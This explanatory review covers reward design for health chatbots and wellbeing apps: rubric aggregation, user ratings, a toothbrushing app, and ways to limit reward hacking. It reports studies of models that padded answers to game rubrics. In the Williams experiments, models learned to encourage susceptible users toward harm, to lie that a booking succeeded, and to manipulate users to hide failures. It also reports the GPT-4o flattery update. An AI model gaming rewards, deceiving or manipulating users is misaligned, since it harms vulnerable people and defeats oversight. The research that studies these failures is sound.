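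Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and adding a risky, unnecessary test did not lower it. Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the drop from deleting the recommendation could not be distinguished from the effect of rewording.

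### Criteria that must be met together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. This is a *conjunctive* rule:

group score = 1 if the answer meets every criterion in the group, otherwise 0

reward = sum of (group weight × group score) ÷ sum of the group weights

A group's weight is the total weight of its criteria. For a criterion that describes a mistake, avoiding the mistake counts as meeting it.

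In the chest-pain example, the ambulance and the advice not to drive could form one group with a weight of 16, and the other three criteria could form another with a weight of 14. The first answer still scores 16/30, or 0.53. The second now scores 14/30, or 0.47, because its advice not to drive earns no points without the ambulance, so training would favour the first answer.

Grouping also changes how much the model gains by learning to include an item. Under the sum, always including the advice not to drive adds 0.2 to the reward, whatever else the answer contains. With groups, the gain depends on how often the model also mentions the ambulance. It is about 0.05 if the model does so in one answer out of ten and 0.53 if it always does.

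In ProRubric, a language model sorts the items in each rubric into two to five groups before training. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The table gives the results for the 4B model, and those that involved training are averaged over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
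|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures, but its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers point out that the untrained model met few of the detailed requirements, so its answers were appropriate but thin. But a parent who needs to know whether to take a baby to hospital might still be better off with the untrained model.

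ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. In the paper's rubric for someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups. The group for recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that failed that group and met the other three would earn 0.75.

Shorter answers alone did not help, as the table shows. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model helped only when it was so strong that the model learned little.

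The researchers also trained the model to imitate example answers, each picked as the best of six by rubric score. This raised its appropriateness to 66.3, above the untrained model and every model trained with a reward, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six optimises answers for the rubric far less than 300 steps of training with a reward do, which may be why appropriateness did not fall. The example answers may also have been better than anything the small model could write. However, imitation training lowered the model's score on medical exam questions by nearly six points.

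All these appropriateness scores come from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and no clinician read the answers. The judge's agreement with physicians was 0.62 overall, close to the physicians' agreement with each other (0.65), but it was only 0.45, worse than guessing, on how detailed an answer should be. That is a serious weakness in a study of answers that grew too long. The weighted sum also made the answers less appropriate when two other models judged them, but by 19 and 8 points instead of 28, so the fall is much more certain than its size.

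It is also unclear how far the results apply to the much larger models that patients use. An 8B model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum and to 45.8 under ProRubric. A leading model that reliably recognises an emergency would be less likely to skip the referral, though it could still raise its score by padding its answers.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring

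If rubrics fail because they omit correctness and brevity, developers should add those criteria. But if they fail because they add the scores for all criteria together, new criteria would be outweighed just as the existing ones are.

The best evidence against summing scores on the criteria comes from the test that grouped the original criteria without rewording them. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, or about a third. The other successful methods are harder to interpret because ProRubric's failure clauses are in effect new criteria, and a judge that gives one overall mark can penalise rambling even if it isn't on the checklist.

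The same paper also has evidence that missing criteria are part of the problem. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Under ProRubric, it raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it is nearly the same as what the test measures. But grouping and the added criterion together raised the score more than either did alone, which suggests that they correct partly separate faults.

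In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues report a result that seems at first to contradict this. When they added two general criteria to RubricHub's medical rubrics, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, the answers hardly improved.

Their own method, FORK, scores these qualities separately. It divides the answer into sentences and calculates *precision*, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. To judge necessity, it gives each criterion one credit and splits it among the sentences that help to meet it. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The usual rubric score is called *recall*. FORK combines the two, in its simplest form, as:

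reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, while a plain average would give 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. GPT-5.4 compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric.

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Characters |
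|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The difference in weight may explain why one added criterion helped in the September study and two barely helped here. The September criterion weighed as much as an average ProRubric group, so it made up between a sixth and a third of the total. If Ryu and colleagues' general criteria weighed about as much as the others, two among about thirty would have had little influence. A single yes-or-no verdict on a long answer is also coarse, since removing one unnecessary paragraph out of ten won't change it.

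Another of their tests supports this reading. Replacing FORK's formula with a plain average of precision and recall kept precision high, at 55.3%, but lowered recall to 26.2%, a worse balance than FORK's formula gave. So a sum can prevent padding if unnecessary text lowers the score enough, though in this case the model also left out useful content.

The experiments suggest that both faults are real. Adding a criterion does little if it has a small weight in a long sum, and no rule for combining criteria can penalise something that none of them mentions. Rewarding the model when the judge preferred its answer overall did nearly as well as FORK when measured by the judge's own preference, but it reduced coverage more. Language models did all the judging, as in the September study.

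### Fewer criteria and different scales

Writing a rubric for every question is expensive, and Yang and colleagues at the health company Optum tried to avoid that expense with Health-SCORE. They grouped HealthBench's criteria for tasks with health data by the principle they expressed and, with help from experts, reduced them to 29 reusable criteria. For example, criteria about copying laboratory results faithfully and describing symptoms accurately might both become a rule against inventing facts.

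For each question, a language model selects the relevant criteria. The reward adds 1 for each good feature present, subtracts 1 for each fault, and divides the total by the number of criteria. On the health-data tasks, an 8B model scored 0.345 with this selection step and 0.051 with all 29 criteria.

Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on the original physicians' criteria. Models trained with Health-SCORE did better than those trained with generic rubrics or rubrics written by a language model, and were competitive with those trained on the physicians' own criteria. Their answers did not get longer, which is encouraging after the other studies. But the test mostly measured coverage, and in the September study that kind of score rose while appropriateness fell. Equal weights also mean that missing an emergency lowers the score no more than missing a formatting rule. Yang and colleagues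 warn that models may learn stock phrases and excessive disclaimers.

Alibaba's medical model, described by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Quark Medical Alignment*, combines rubrics with several other rewards that come on different scales. If a correctness score runs from −8 to 8 and a formatting check gives 0 or 1, ordinary variation in the correctness score can outweigh the formatting check when the two are simply added. The Quark system therefore uses fixed reference statistics to convert every reward to a common scale that doesn't shift as the model improves.

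It then adjusts each reward's weight during training, raising it where the model is weak or the risk is high and lowering it where the reward duplicates another. This may make training steadier, but it makes it harder to tell afterwards which trade-off the model learned.

The Alibaba researchers also saw padding early in training, when long, repetitive answers earned points for coverage. They added a penalty for text containing little information and a check that lowers the final score for errors and contradictions. They also limited the points for extra material to twice the points for essential content, so an answer that includes nothing the rubric marks as essential earns no points for extras such as diet advice.

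Xu and colleagues checked the rubric against pairs of answers that people had ranked. When one answer had badly misunderstood the question, the rubric ranked nearly five pairs correctly for every one it got wrong. When the fault was a medical risk, it ranked only five correctly for every four wrong, and when an answer contradicted itself, it was wrong twice as often as right. They conclude that rubrics can't cover every aspect of quality, and they combine rubrics with other reward models, including one based on users' likes and dislikes.

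## User ratings and behaviour as signals of wellbeing

Alibaba's medical model uses users' likes and dislikes alongside its rubric. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people whose health is at stake, but they are not necessarily a better guide to wellbeing than a physician's checklist. Wellbeing is hard to turn into a training signal because it often changes weeks after the advice, when a new job or a divorce may also have affected it. Few services measure it at all. A system that talks to people can also change what they report without improving their lives.

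### Use, approval and reported mood

Developers have three signals of wellbeing that are relatively easy to collect. *Use* is how often people come back and how long they stay. *Approval* is a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers. *Self-reported state* is a person's answer to a question such as how anxious they feel today.

Suppose a man with insomnia writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. One version keeps him company until he feels calmer. Another teaches him a behavioural programme that limits his hours in bed, which tends to make people more tired before they sleep better. The table gives invented results for both versions.

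| | Company | Sleep programme |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the first month | 25 conversations | 8 conversations |
| Approval | Mostly thumbs-up | Several thumbs-down in the first week |
| Mood after a conversation | Calmer | No better for two weeks |
| Sleep after three months | Unchanged | An hour more a night |

Early on, use, approval and self-reported state are all higher for the version that does the user no lasting good. High use can reflect either help or dependence, and use falls when he recovers because he no longer needs the app at night. Approval measures how an answer seems before he knows how things turn out. Self-reported state comes closest to what matters, but the result depends on when the developer asks. A question about sleep at three months would favour the programme if everyone answered it, but people who recovered may have deleted the app and never see the question.

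### A cost for each reminder

The designers of Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, tried to allow for a delayed harm that they could not measure directly. The app is for people at risk of dental disease, who get an electric toothbrush that records their brushing. Twice a day an algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging them to look after their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out its reward:

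brushing quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

reward = brushing quality − cost of the message

The maximum removes any incentive to encourage excessive brushing. The penalty is included because people who get too many messages may stop responding to them.

A full reinforcement learning system could in principle learn this by tracking how each message affects later brushing. Trella and colleagues expected too little data for that, with 140 decisions per person and very erratic brushing, so they used a simpler *contextual bandit*, which considers only the immediate reward of each action. Suppose a message adds 10 seconds to tonight's brushing but leaves the user a little more tired of messages, so that each of the next 14 adds one second less. Overall, the message reduces brushing by four seconds. A bandit counts only the 10 seconds, so it would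 send the message unless the reward included a 14-point penalty for sending it.

The designers could not calculate the true loss for each user, so they set thresholds by judgement and tuned the size of the penalty in simulation. The table shows the values they planned to use. Recent brushing and recent messages are both averaged over the previous week, with later days counting more.

| Recent brushing quality | Share of recent occasions with a message | Cost of another message |
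|---|---|---|
| Any | 50% or less | 0 |
| 111 seconds or less | 50 to 80% | 0 |
| Above 111 seconds | 50 to 80% | 100 |
| 111 seconds or less | Above 80% | 100 |
| Above 111 seconds | Above 80% | 200 |

These penalties are high, since a message with a 100-point penalty has to add 100 seconds of good brushing on average to be worth sending. The first penalty applies sooner to people who already brush well, because the researchers expected them to lose patience sooner.

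In the simulations, a reward with no penalty for messages gave the worst brushing every time, both for the average user and for those who brushed least. So an algorithm told to maximise brushing at each session achieved less brushing in total than one whose reward included the penalty. But the simulated users lost interest in messages at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. Trella and colleagues had built them from the records of 13 people who never received any messages, so they had to assume how users would respond. The simulations therefore show that the penalty works if people tire of messages in the way the designers assumed.

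The researchers also judged the downside of the messages only by its effect on brushing. This leaves out any irritation felt by someone who brushes just as well.

### What the toothbrushing trials have found

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined what the algorithm had learned from the 72 people with usable data. They compared its estimates of how much a message helped in a given situation with estimates from 500 simulated trials in which messages had no benefit in that situation.

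The algorithm had learned that messages helped in the evening for people who had been brushing poorly (about 28 seconds), had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that messages did not help in the morning for people who brushed for about 100 seconds and had opened the app. In a third situation, the algorithm appeared to have found a benefit, but the same pattern often arose by chance in the simulations. The paper leaves the trial's main health analysis to a separate publication.

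A more basic problem was that the app timed its messages by the brushing times people gave when they enrolled, and never updated them. In a later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a message and brushed. The brushing came first in 47.6% of them. The algorithm presumably still credited these late messages with brushing sessions they couldn't have improved, which would make useful messages harder to tell from useless ones.

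Gullapalli and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts each person's next brushing time from past behaviour. A second trial now uses it, and they have reported results for the first 20 people to finish. People brushed within three hours after the predicted message time on 58.8% of occasions, compared with 48.8% for the times they had supplied themselves. When the window was two hours or less, the difference could be due to chance. Recorded behaviour was a better guide than self-report here, probably because people's routines had changed since they were asked, or had never quite matched their descriptions.

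The second trial has a control group, so it should show whether better timing leads to better brushing. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence* lists 230 adults, half of whom will use the toothbrush without the coaching. The main outcome is how often and how long they brush over 19 weeks. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* gives September 2027 as the planned completion date.

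The trial may not show whether penalising the system for sending messages was a good idea. According to Gullapalli and colleagues, the new system sends each message with a fixed probability of 0.5, for an average of one a day. The registry entry describes an algorithm that also adjusts the frequency and content of messages, so the full design may be more complicated.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

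A chatbot's ratings come from the person it has just been talking to, so it can raise them by changing that person's mind or by hiding its mistakes. By contrast, an electric toothbrush records brushing the same way regardless of what messages its owner has received.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round it talked to many users, played by another language model, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and started the next round from the updated model.

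In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot supported it. The original model almost never gave such support, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use, theft and violence, and sometimes advised users on how to carry them out.

Most people who talk to a therapist would not reward that, so the researchers next made only some of the users susceptible. A background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the text did not call the susceptible users gullible.

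An example shows why such targeting raises approval. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users like harmful encouragement, and good advice pleases 800 of the other 980. Approval is 80% if the system gives everyone good advice, 2% if it encourages everyone, and 82% if it encourages only the 20 and gives the rest good advice. The developer sees approval rise by two points and has no reason to suspect a problem.

Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. A health chatbot that remembers its users has much more information it could exploit.

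These experiments used only simulated users, whose susceptibility was much easier to spot than real people's would be. The models are also old and small, although Williams and colleagues found the same problem in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users rate answers in this way. It seems likely that some do, since people often enjoy agreement and rarely return to change a rating when the advice turns out badly.

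### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data.

They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, however users had rated them. They tested four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but some borderline ones got through, and the model still learned from them to encourage users.

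In another setting, the filter led the chatbot to replace one kind of deception with another. The chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Trained on ratings alone, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter mostly missed this because any single remark about the weather looks harmless.

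Ordinary safety tests didn't reveal the damage either. The trained models often scored close to the original model on flattery and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still encouraged susceptible users. Tests can detect targeted behaviour only if they include the users the model targets, and general benchmarks aren't designed to include them.

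### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

In a longer account that May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter users. Because the changes were combined, it is hard to tell how much the ratings contributed.

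They could have done so in a simple way. When a developer adds a new term to a weighted sum, the other terms have less influence on the total. If the new term favours agreement even slightly, it can weaken whatever was discouraging flattery, without anyone deciding to remove it.

OpenAI also tests promising models on a small number of users before release. It compares these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These signals again measure approval and use, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well. Unlike the ACCORD trial, such a test does not count harms separately.

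Flattering every user is probably less dangerous than singling out a few vulnerable ones, because when everyone is flattered, someone notices.

### Testing answers to people in distress

OpenAI has since published scores for how its models respond to vulnerable users. When it made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it reported meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a further update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. OpenAI reported that responses falling short of what it wanted dropped by 65 to 80%.

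In an addendum to GPT-5's technical documentation, OpenAI compared the August and October versions. Higher scores are better.

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Expressed intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |

The August scores are surprisingly low for a model that OpenAI had just praised for avoiding emotional reliance, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still do badly on a hard test. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations and that the evaluations are new and may change. Still, a reader in August who saw only the comparison with GPT-4o could not have known how much the model could still improve.

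All of these figures come from the company that built the models. They measure answers, which makes them closer to the physicians' rubrics than to any signal from users. They also share the rubrics' weakness, because an answer can meet all the experts' criteria and leave the person no better a month later. The tests have one clear advantage over ratings, which is that an expert can mark a reply as dangerous even if a user in crisis may well give it a thumbs-up because it was what they hoped to hear.

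Some risks appear only over many messages. In 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the things it needed to improve, and it has since developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise such risks. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do not inconvenience ordinary users, but it also means that user approval in those chats could not have shown the developers whether the summaries were worth adding.

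### Asking again later

A developer could instead ask users what they think of the advice after they have seen its results. The delay would stop some of the tricks in Williams and colleagues' experiments from earning good ratings. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will not reward the chatbot for claiming to have booked one. But a traveller whom the chatbot talked out of the trip by citing the weather never learns that the booking had failed, and may still be grateful for the advice.

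Delayed ratings also make it harder to tell which answer helped. If the man with insomnia sleeps better after three months and 25 conversations, the developer can't tell from his survey response which conversation made the difference. Such a survey is better suited to comparing whole versions of a system. The developer assigns users to versions at random, then asks everyone about their sleep or mood months later, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. Because assignment is random, new jobs and divorces should be about equally common in each group and so should not bias the comparison.

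A trial would need about 3,500 people per group to detect a small rise in life satisfaction, which is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. For a large service, getting answers from people who have left would be harder than recruiting enough participants, since a survey of only current users would miss people who left because they had recovered or been badly harmed. A trial could also compare only a handful of versions, so it would be used to check a system trained on faster signals.

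### When protection becomes paternalism

If approval is a poor guide to wellbeing, developers may be tempted to decide for themselves what is good for users. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model that follows the company's safety rules more consistently, even if the user had chosen a different model.

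The objection is that adults are entitled to make choices that others think bad for them, and usually know more about their own lives than a chatbot. A woman who wants to stop chemotherapy may have thought about it for months. If the system treats her question as a sign of distress and keeps steering her towards counselling, it fails her even if its answer scores well. People who drink or take drugs may also want frank advice on reducing the danger, and if the system lectures them, they may turn to less reliable sources.

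Detection errors make the objection stronger. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve acute distress, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 1,089 conversations, of which only about one in twelve involves acute distress. The 999 mistakes do little harm if the chatbot just answers more slowly and carefully, but a lot if it refuses to continue or alerts someone. A developer can therefore justify a mild response on much weaker evidence than a drastic one.

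A system's own claim to be acting for someone's good is also poor evidence that it is. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied to susceptible users. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and quite often it proposed to manipulate or deceive users for their own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, however. Telling a model to pursue wellbeing instead of approval would not help much if training still rewarded approval, because the model could learn to describe seeking approval as pursuing wellbeing.

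When a developer stops training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, users can still ask for whatever they like and the chatbot can still provide it. Their momentary approval no longer shapes how the model treats them and everyone else. Paternalism is a fairer charge against a system that refuses a request or answers a different one without telling the user.

Some conflicts are between two things the same person wants. A man trying to quit smoking may ask in the morning for help resisting cigarettes, then ask at midnight for reasons to have just one. A system that holds him to his morning request is enforcing his own decision, provided he made it freely and can cancel it. People who join the Oralytics trial make a similar choice when they agree to reminders because they want to brush their teeth better. A chatbot could offer the same arrangement by asking users in advance what they want from it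 and when they would like it to disagree with them.

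## Limiting an optimiser whose objective is incomplete

Asking people in advance what they want helps only with the wishes they think to mention. Some factor will still be missing from the objective, and the developer usually doesn't know which one. Several methods are meant to limit the resulting harm. Most restrict how far a system can pursue its proxy, which also reduces the benefit it could bring.

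### Staying near known practice

A proxy tends to look sensible because it follows the true goal in everyday conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues define those conditions as the situations that arise under a base policy, such as doctors' usual practice, and define reward hacking as earning less true reward than that policy. If nobody has checked whether the proxy follows the goal outside those situations, an obvious precaution is to keep the system mostly within them.

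The researchers proved how much this precaution can guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Each situation has a ratio, which is the share of time the new policy spends in it divided by the base policy's share. D is the average of these ratios over the new policy's time, minus 1. It is zero if both policies produce the same situations equally often, and infinite if the new policy enters a situation that the base policy never does.

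Suppose r is 0.8 and doctors use a certain drug in 10% of decisions. If a system doubles that to 20% and changes nothing else, D is 0.11, and the proxy must improve by more than 0.2 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. If the system uses the drug in 50% of decisions, the threshold is 0.8 standard deviations. If doctors use a drug in only 0.1% of decisions and the system raises that to 10%, the threshold is 1.9.

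During training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √D from the proxy reward. They estimate D with a second neural network, which learns to tell which of the two policies a situation came from.

Chatbot developers already penalise departures from a starting model, but they compare the two models' actions rather than the situations those actions lead to. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single message. Comparing actions is not enough for insulin dosing, where a series of doses just below normal can lead to dangerously high glucose. A penalty on situations detects this because time spent at high glucose is itself a departure. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, when one decision affects the next, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a minimum gain in the true objective.

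The table shows true reward in two of the simulators described earlier. In insulin dosing, the proxy was the patient's expected cost and the true reward was her health.

| Training | Epidemic | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.3 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −29.6 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions | −12.3 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on situations | −10.7 | −54.7 |
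| Proxy with a penalty on situations and actions together | −11.2 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −2.7 | −43.4 |

Penalising actions prevented the disaster but brought no real improvement over the base policy. In insulin dosing, the best penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training directly on health, even though the proxy contained only costs. In the epidemic, the best version the researchers tried reached −10.2, about a fifth of the possible improvement.

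These figures probably overstate how well the penalty works, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

### Planning for the worst plausible goal

In their April 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. For each policy, they find the reward in this set that gives it the lowest score. They then train the system to make that lowest score as high as possible. The calculation reduces to one formula, with the same symbols and units as before:

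worst-case gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy gain²)

If r is 0.8, D is 1.78 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation, this formula guarantees a true gain of 0.27, compared with 0.25 under the earlier one. Both guarantees fall to zero when the proxy gain is 0.8, so the newer formula guarantees a larger gain but doesn't guarantee one for any more policies.

The two methods also earned similar true rewards in insulin dosing, where the newer one scored −48.2 thousand and Laidlaw and colleagues' scored −49.7 thousand, compared with −79.7 thousand for the base policy in these runs. In the epidemic, the newer method scored −11.0, the older one −12.8 and the base policy −12.0. But the older method reached −11.1 once Liu and colleagues trained its second network more thoroughly, so most of the improvement came from estimating the departure better.

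The newer method's advantage was much clearer in the worst case. On a scale where the base policy scores zero, the newer method's worst-case score for insulin dosing was −1.7, compared with −27.5 for the older method and −8.8 for the older method with the better network. Even −1.7 is negative, so under some goal that fits the assumed correlation, the newer method would leave patients worse off than the base policy does.

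Liu and colleagues also tried a version that is given the factors in the reward but not their weights. It earned the highest true reward in the epidemic, −9.9. Under the worst weights for the proxy's factors, it still beat the base policy, scoring 0.65, but its worst-case score fell to −0.17 when the researchers included political cost, which the proxy omits. A list of factors can protect against wrong weights, but it protects less when it is incomplete.

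Both methods depend on the correlation r, which nobody knows in advance. Assuming a low correlation as a precaution made results worse in these experiments.

| Assumed correlation | True reward in insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −169.3 |
| 0.3 | −118.3 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 |

Every assumed correlation of 0.6 or lower left patients worse off than the base policy, and the same happened in the epidemic. Liu and colleagues explain that a low value makes training too conservative, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a system could copy the base policy and score zero in the worst case. The policy trained with a correlation of 0.1 scored −318 in the worst case, so training must have failed to find the cautious policy that the method is meant to produce.

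A designer could estimate the correlation by asking doctors to score a sample of situations. If 100 independent situations gave a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.86. But the scores would have to reflect the missing factor, even if the doctors couldn't name it.

### Stopping early

Another option is to keep the proxy but stop training before optimising it does harm. Karwowski and colleagues used geometry to work out when to stop.

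Each policy can be described by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. If every combination has its own axis, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. Steepest ascent on a proxy reward moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

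The true reward rises as long as the path is less than 90° from the true reward's direction. Suppose the designer is confident that the proxy and the true reward are at most 40° apart. If a face turns the path 30° away from the proxy, the path is at most 70° from the true reward, and training can continue. If the face turns it 60°, the path could be 100° from the true reward, so the true reward might be falling and training should stop.

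With this rule, the true reward never falls during training, provided that the assumed limit on the angle is right. The designer doesn't have to know which factor is missing. However, training may stop too soon. When the path turns 60°, the true reward could also lie on the same side as the turn, only 20° from the path, in which case further training would have brought large gains. Karwowski and colleagues derived limits on how much reward can be lost by stopping early.

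The guarantee is also relative to the starting policy. In one of the paper's illustrations, training starts from a policy that chooses at random, but an improvement on random insulin doses would not be reassuring. A medical system would need to start from a policy that doctors already accept. The rule also has to track the path through the solid, which is much harder for a large neural network than for a small simulation. Developers of large networks may have to use indirect warning signs, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found in their rubric experiments.

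### Penalising side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that must leave every omitted factor exactly as it was. Any improvement in a suitable proxy then improves overall health, because nothing else has changed. In the earlier four-factor example, optimising a one-factor proxy would raise the patient's total from 16 to 19.2, where it would stay instead of later falling. But a designer can't easily protect a large set of factors without knowing what they are.

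Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of side effects that don't require a list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise the difference between the world with the system and the world without it. This penalty suits medicine badly because treatment is meant to change the patient. Someone cured of pneumonia is very different from the same person left untreated, so the most successful treatments would incur some of the largest penalties.

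*Relative reachability*, a measure from Krakovna and colleagues, counts only lost options:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, ease of reaching the state after doing nothing − ease of reaching it after the action)

Suppose a woman has an infected foot. Antibiotics would close off few options, but an amputation would rule out every future in which she walks on both feet, so it would incur a larger penalty.

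Whether amputating incurs a penalty depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means never treating her, she might die, and even a needless amputation would then incur no penalty because it leaves her with more options than death does. If it means waiting one step, antibiotics could still save her foot afterwards, so amputating would incur the penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in how well the system could achieve a set of other goals. If one of those goals is helping a patient walk, a successful knee replacement incurs a penalty just as a harmful operation does, because the standard version counts increases as well as decreases.

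Neither measure accounts for how much a loss matters to the patient. Relative reachability, in its basic form, gives every state equal weight, so losing the use of a hand could count for no more than losing some trivial option. The measures also can't protect anything missing from the system's description of the patient. If her records don't include loneliness, a plan that keeps her at home alone will appear to cause her no loss. Krakovna and colleagues tested their measures in small grid worlds, where the description of the world was complete.

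### Revising the objective

After choosing a treatment, doctors usually see the patient again and adjust the plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, similar reviews can keep an optimiser with an incomplete objective from doing harm.

At each review, a person looks at the current state and writes a new proxy from the factors with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that would improve overall health most for each extra unit of resource. The theorem guarantees that small improvements in this proxy also improve overall health. The person revises the proxy again before the state changes so much that other factors matter more.

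In the four-factor example, suppose the patient's scores are 8, 4, 4 and 2, which use all 100 units and total 18. The lowest factor has the highest sensitivity, so the proxy should include it. Raising it from 2 to 3 takes 5 units from the other factors. Even if the optimiser takes them all from one of the factors at 4, that factor falls only to 3.3 and the total rises to 18.3. Without further revision of the proxy, the optimiser would eventually sacrifice the other factors.

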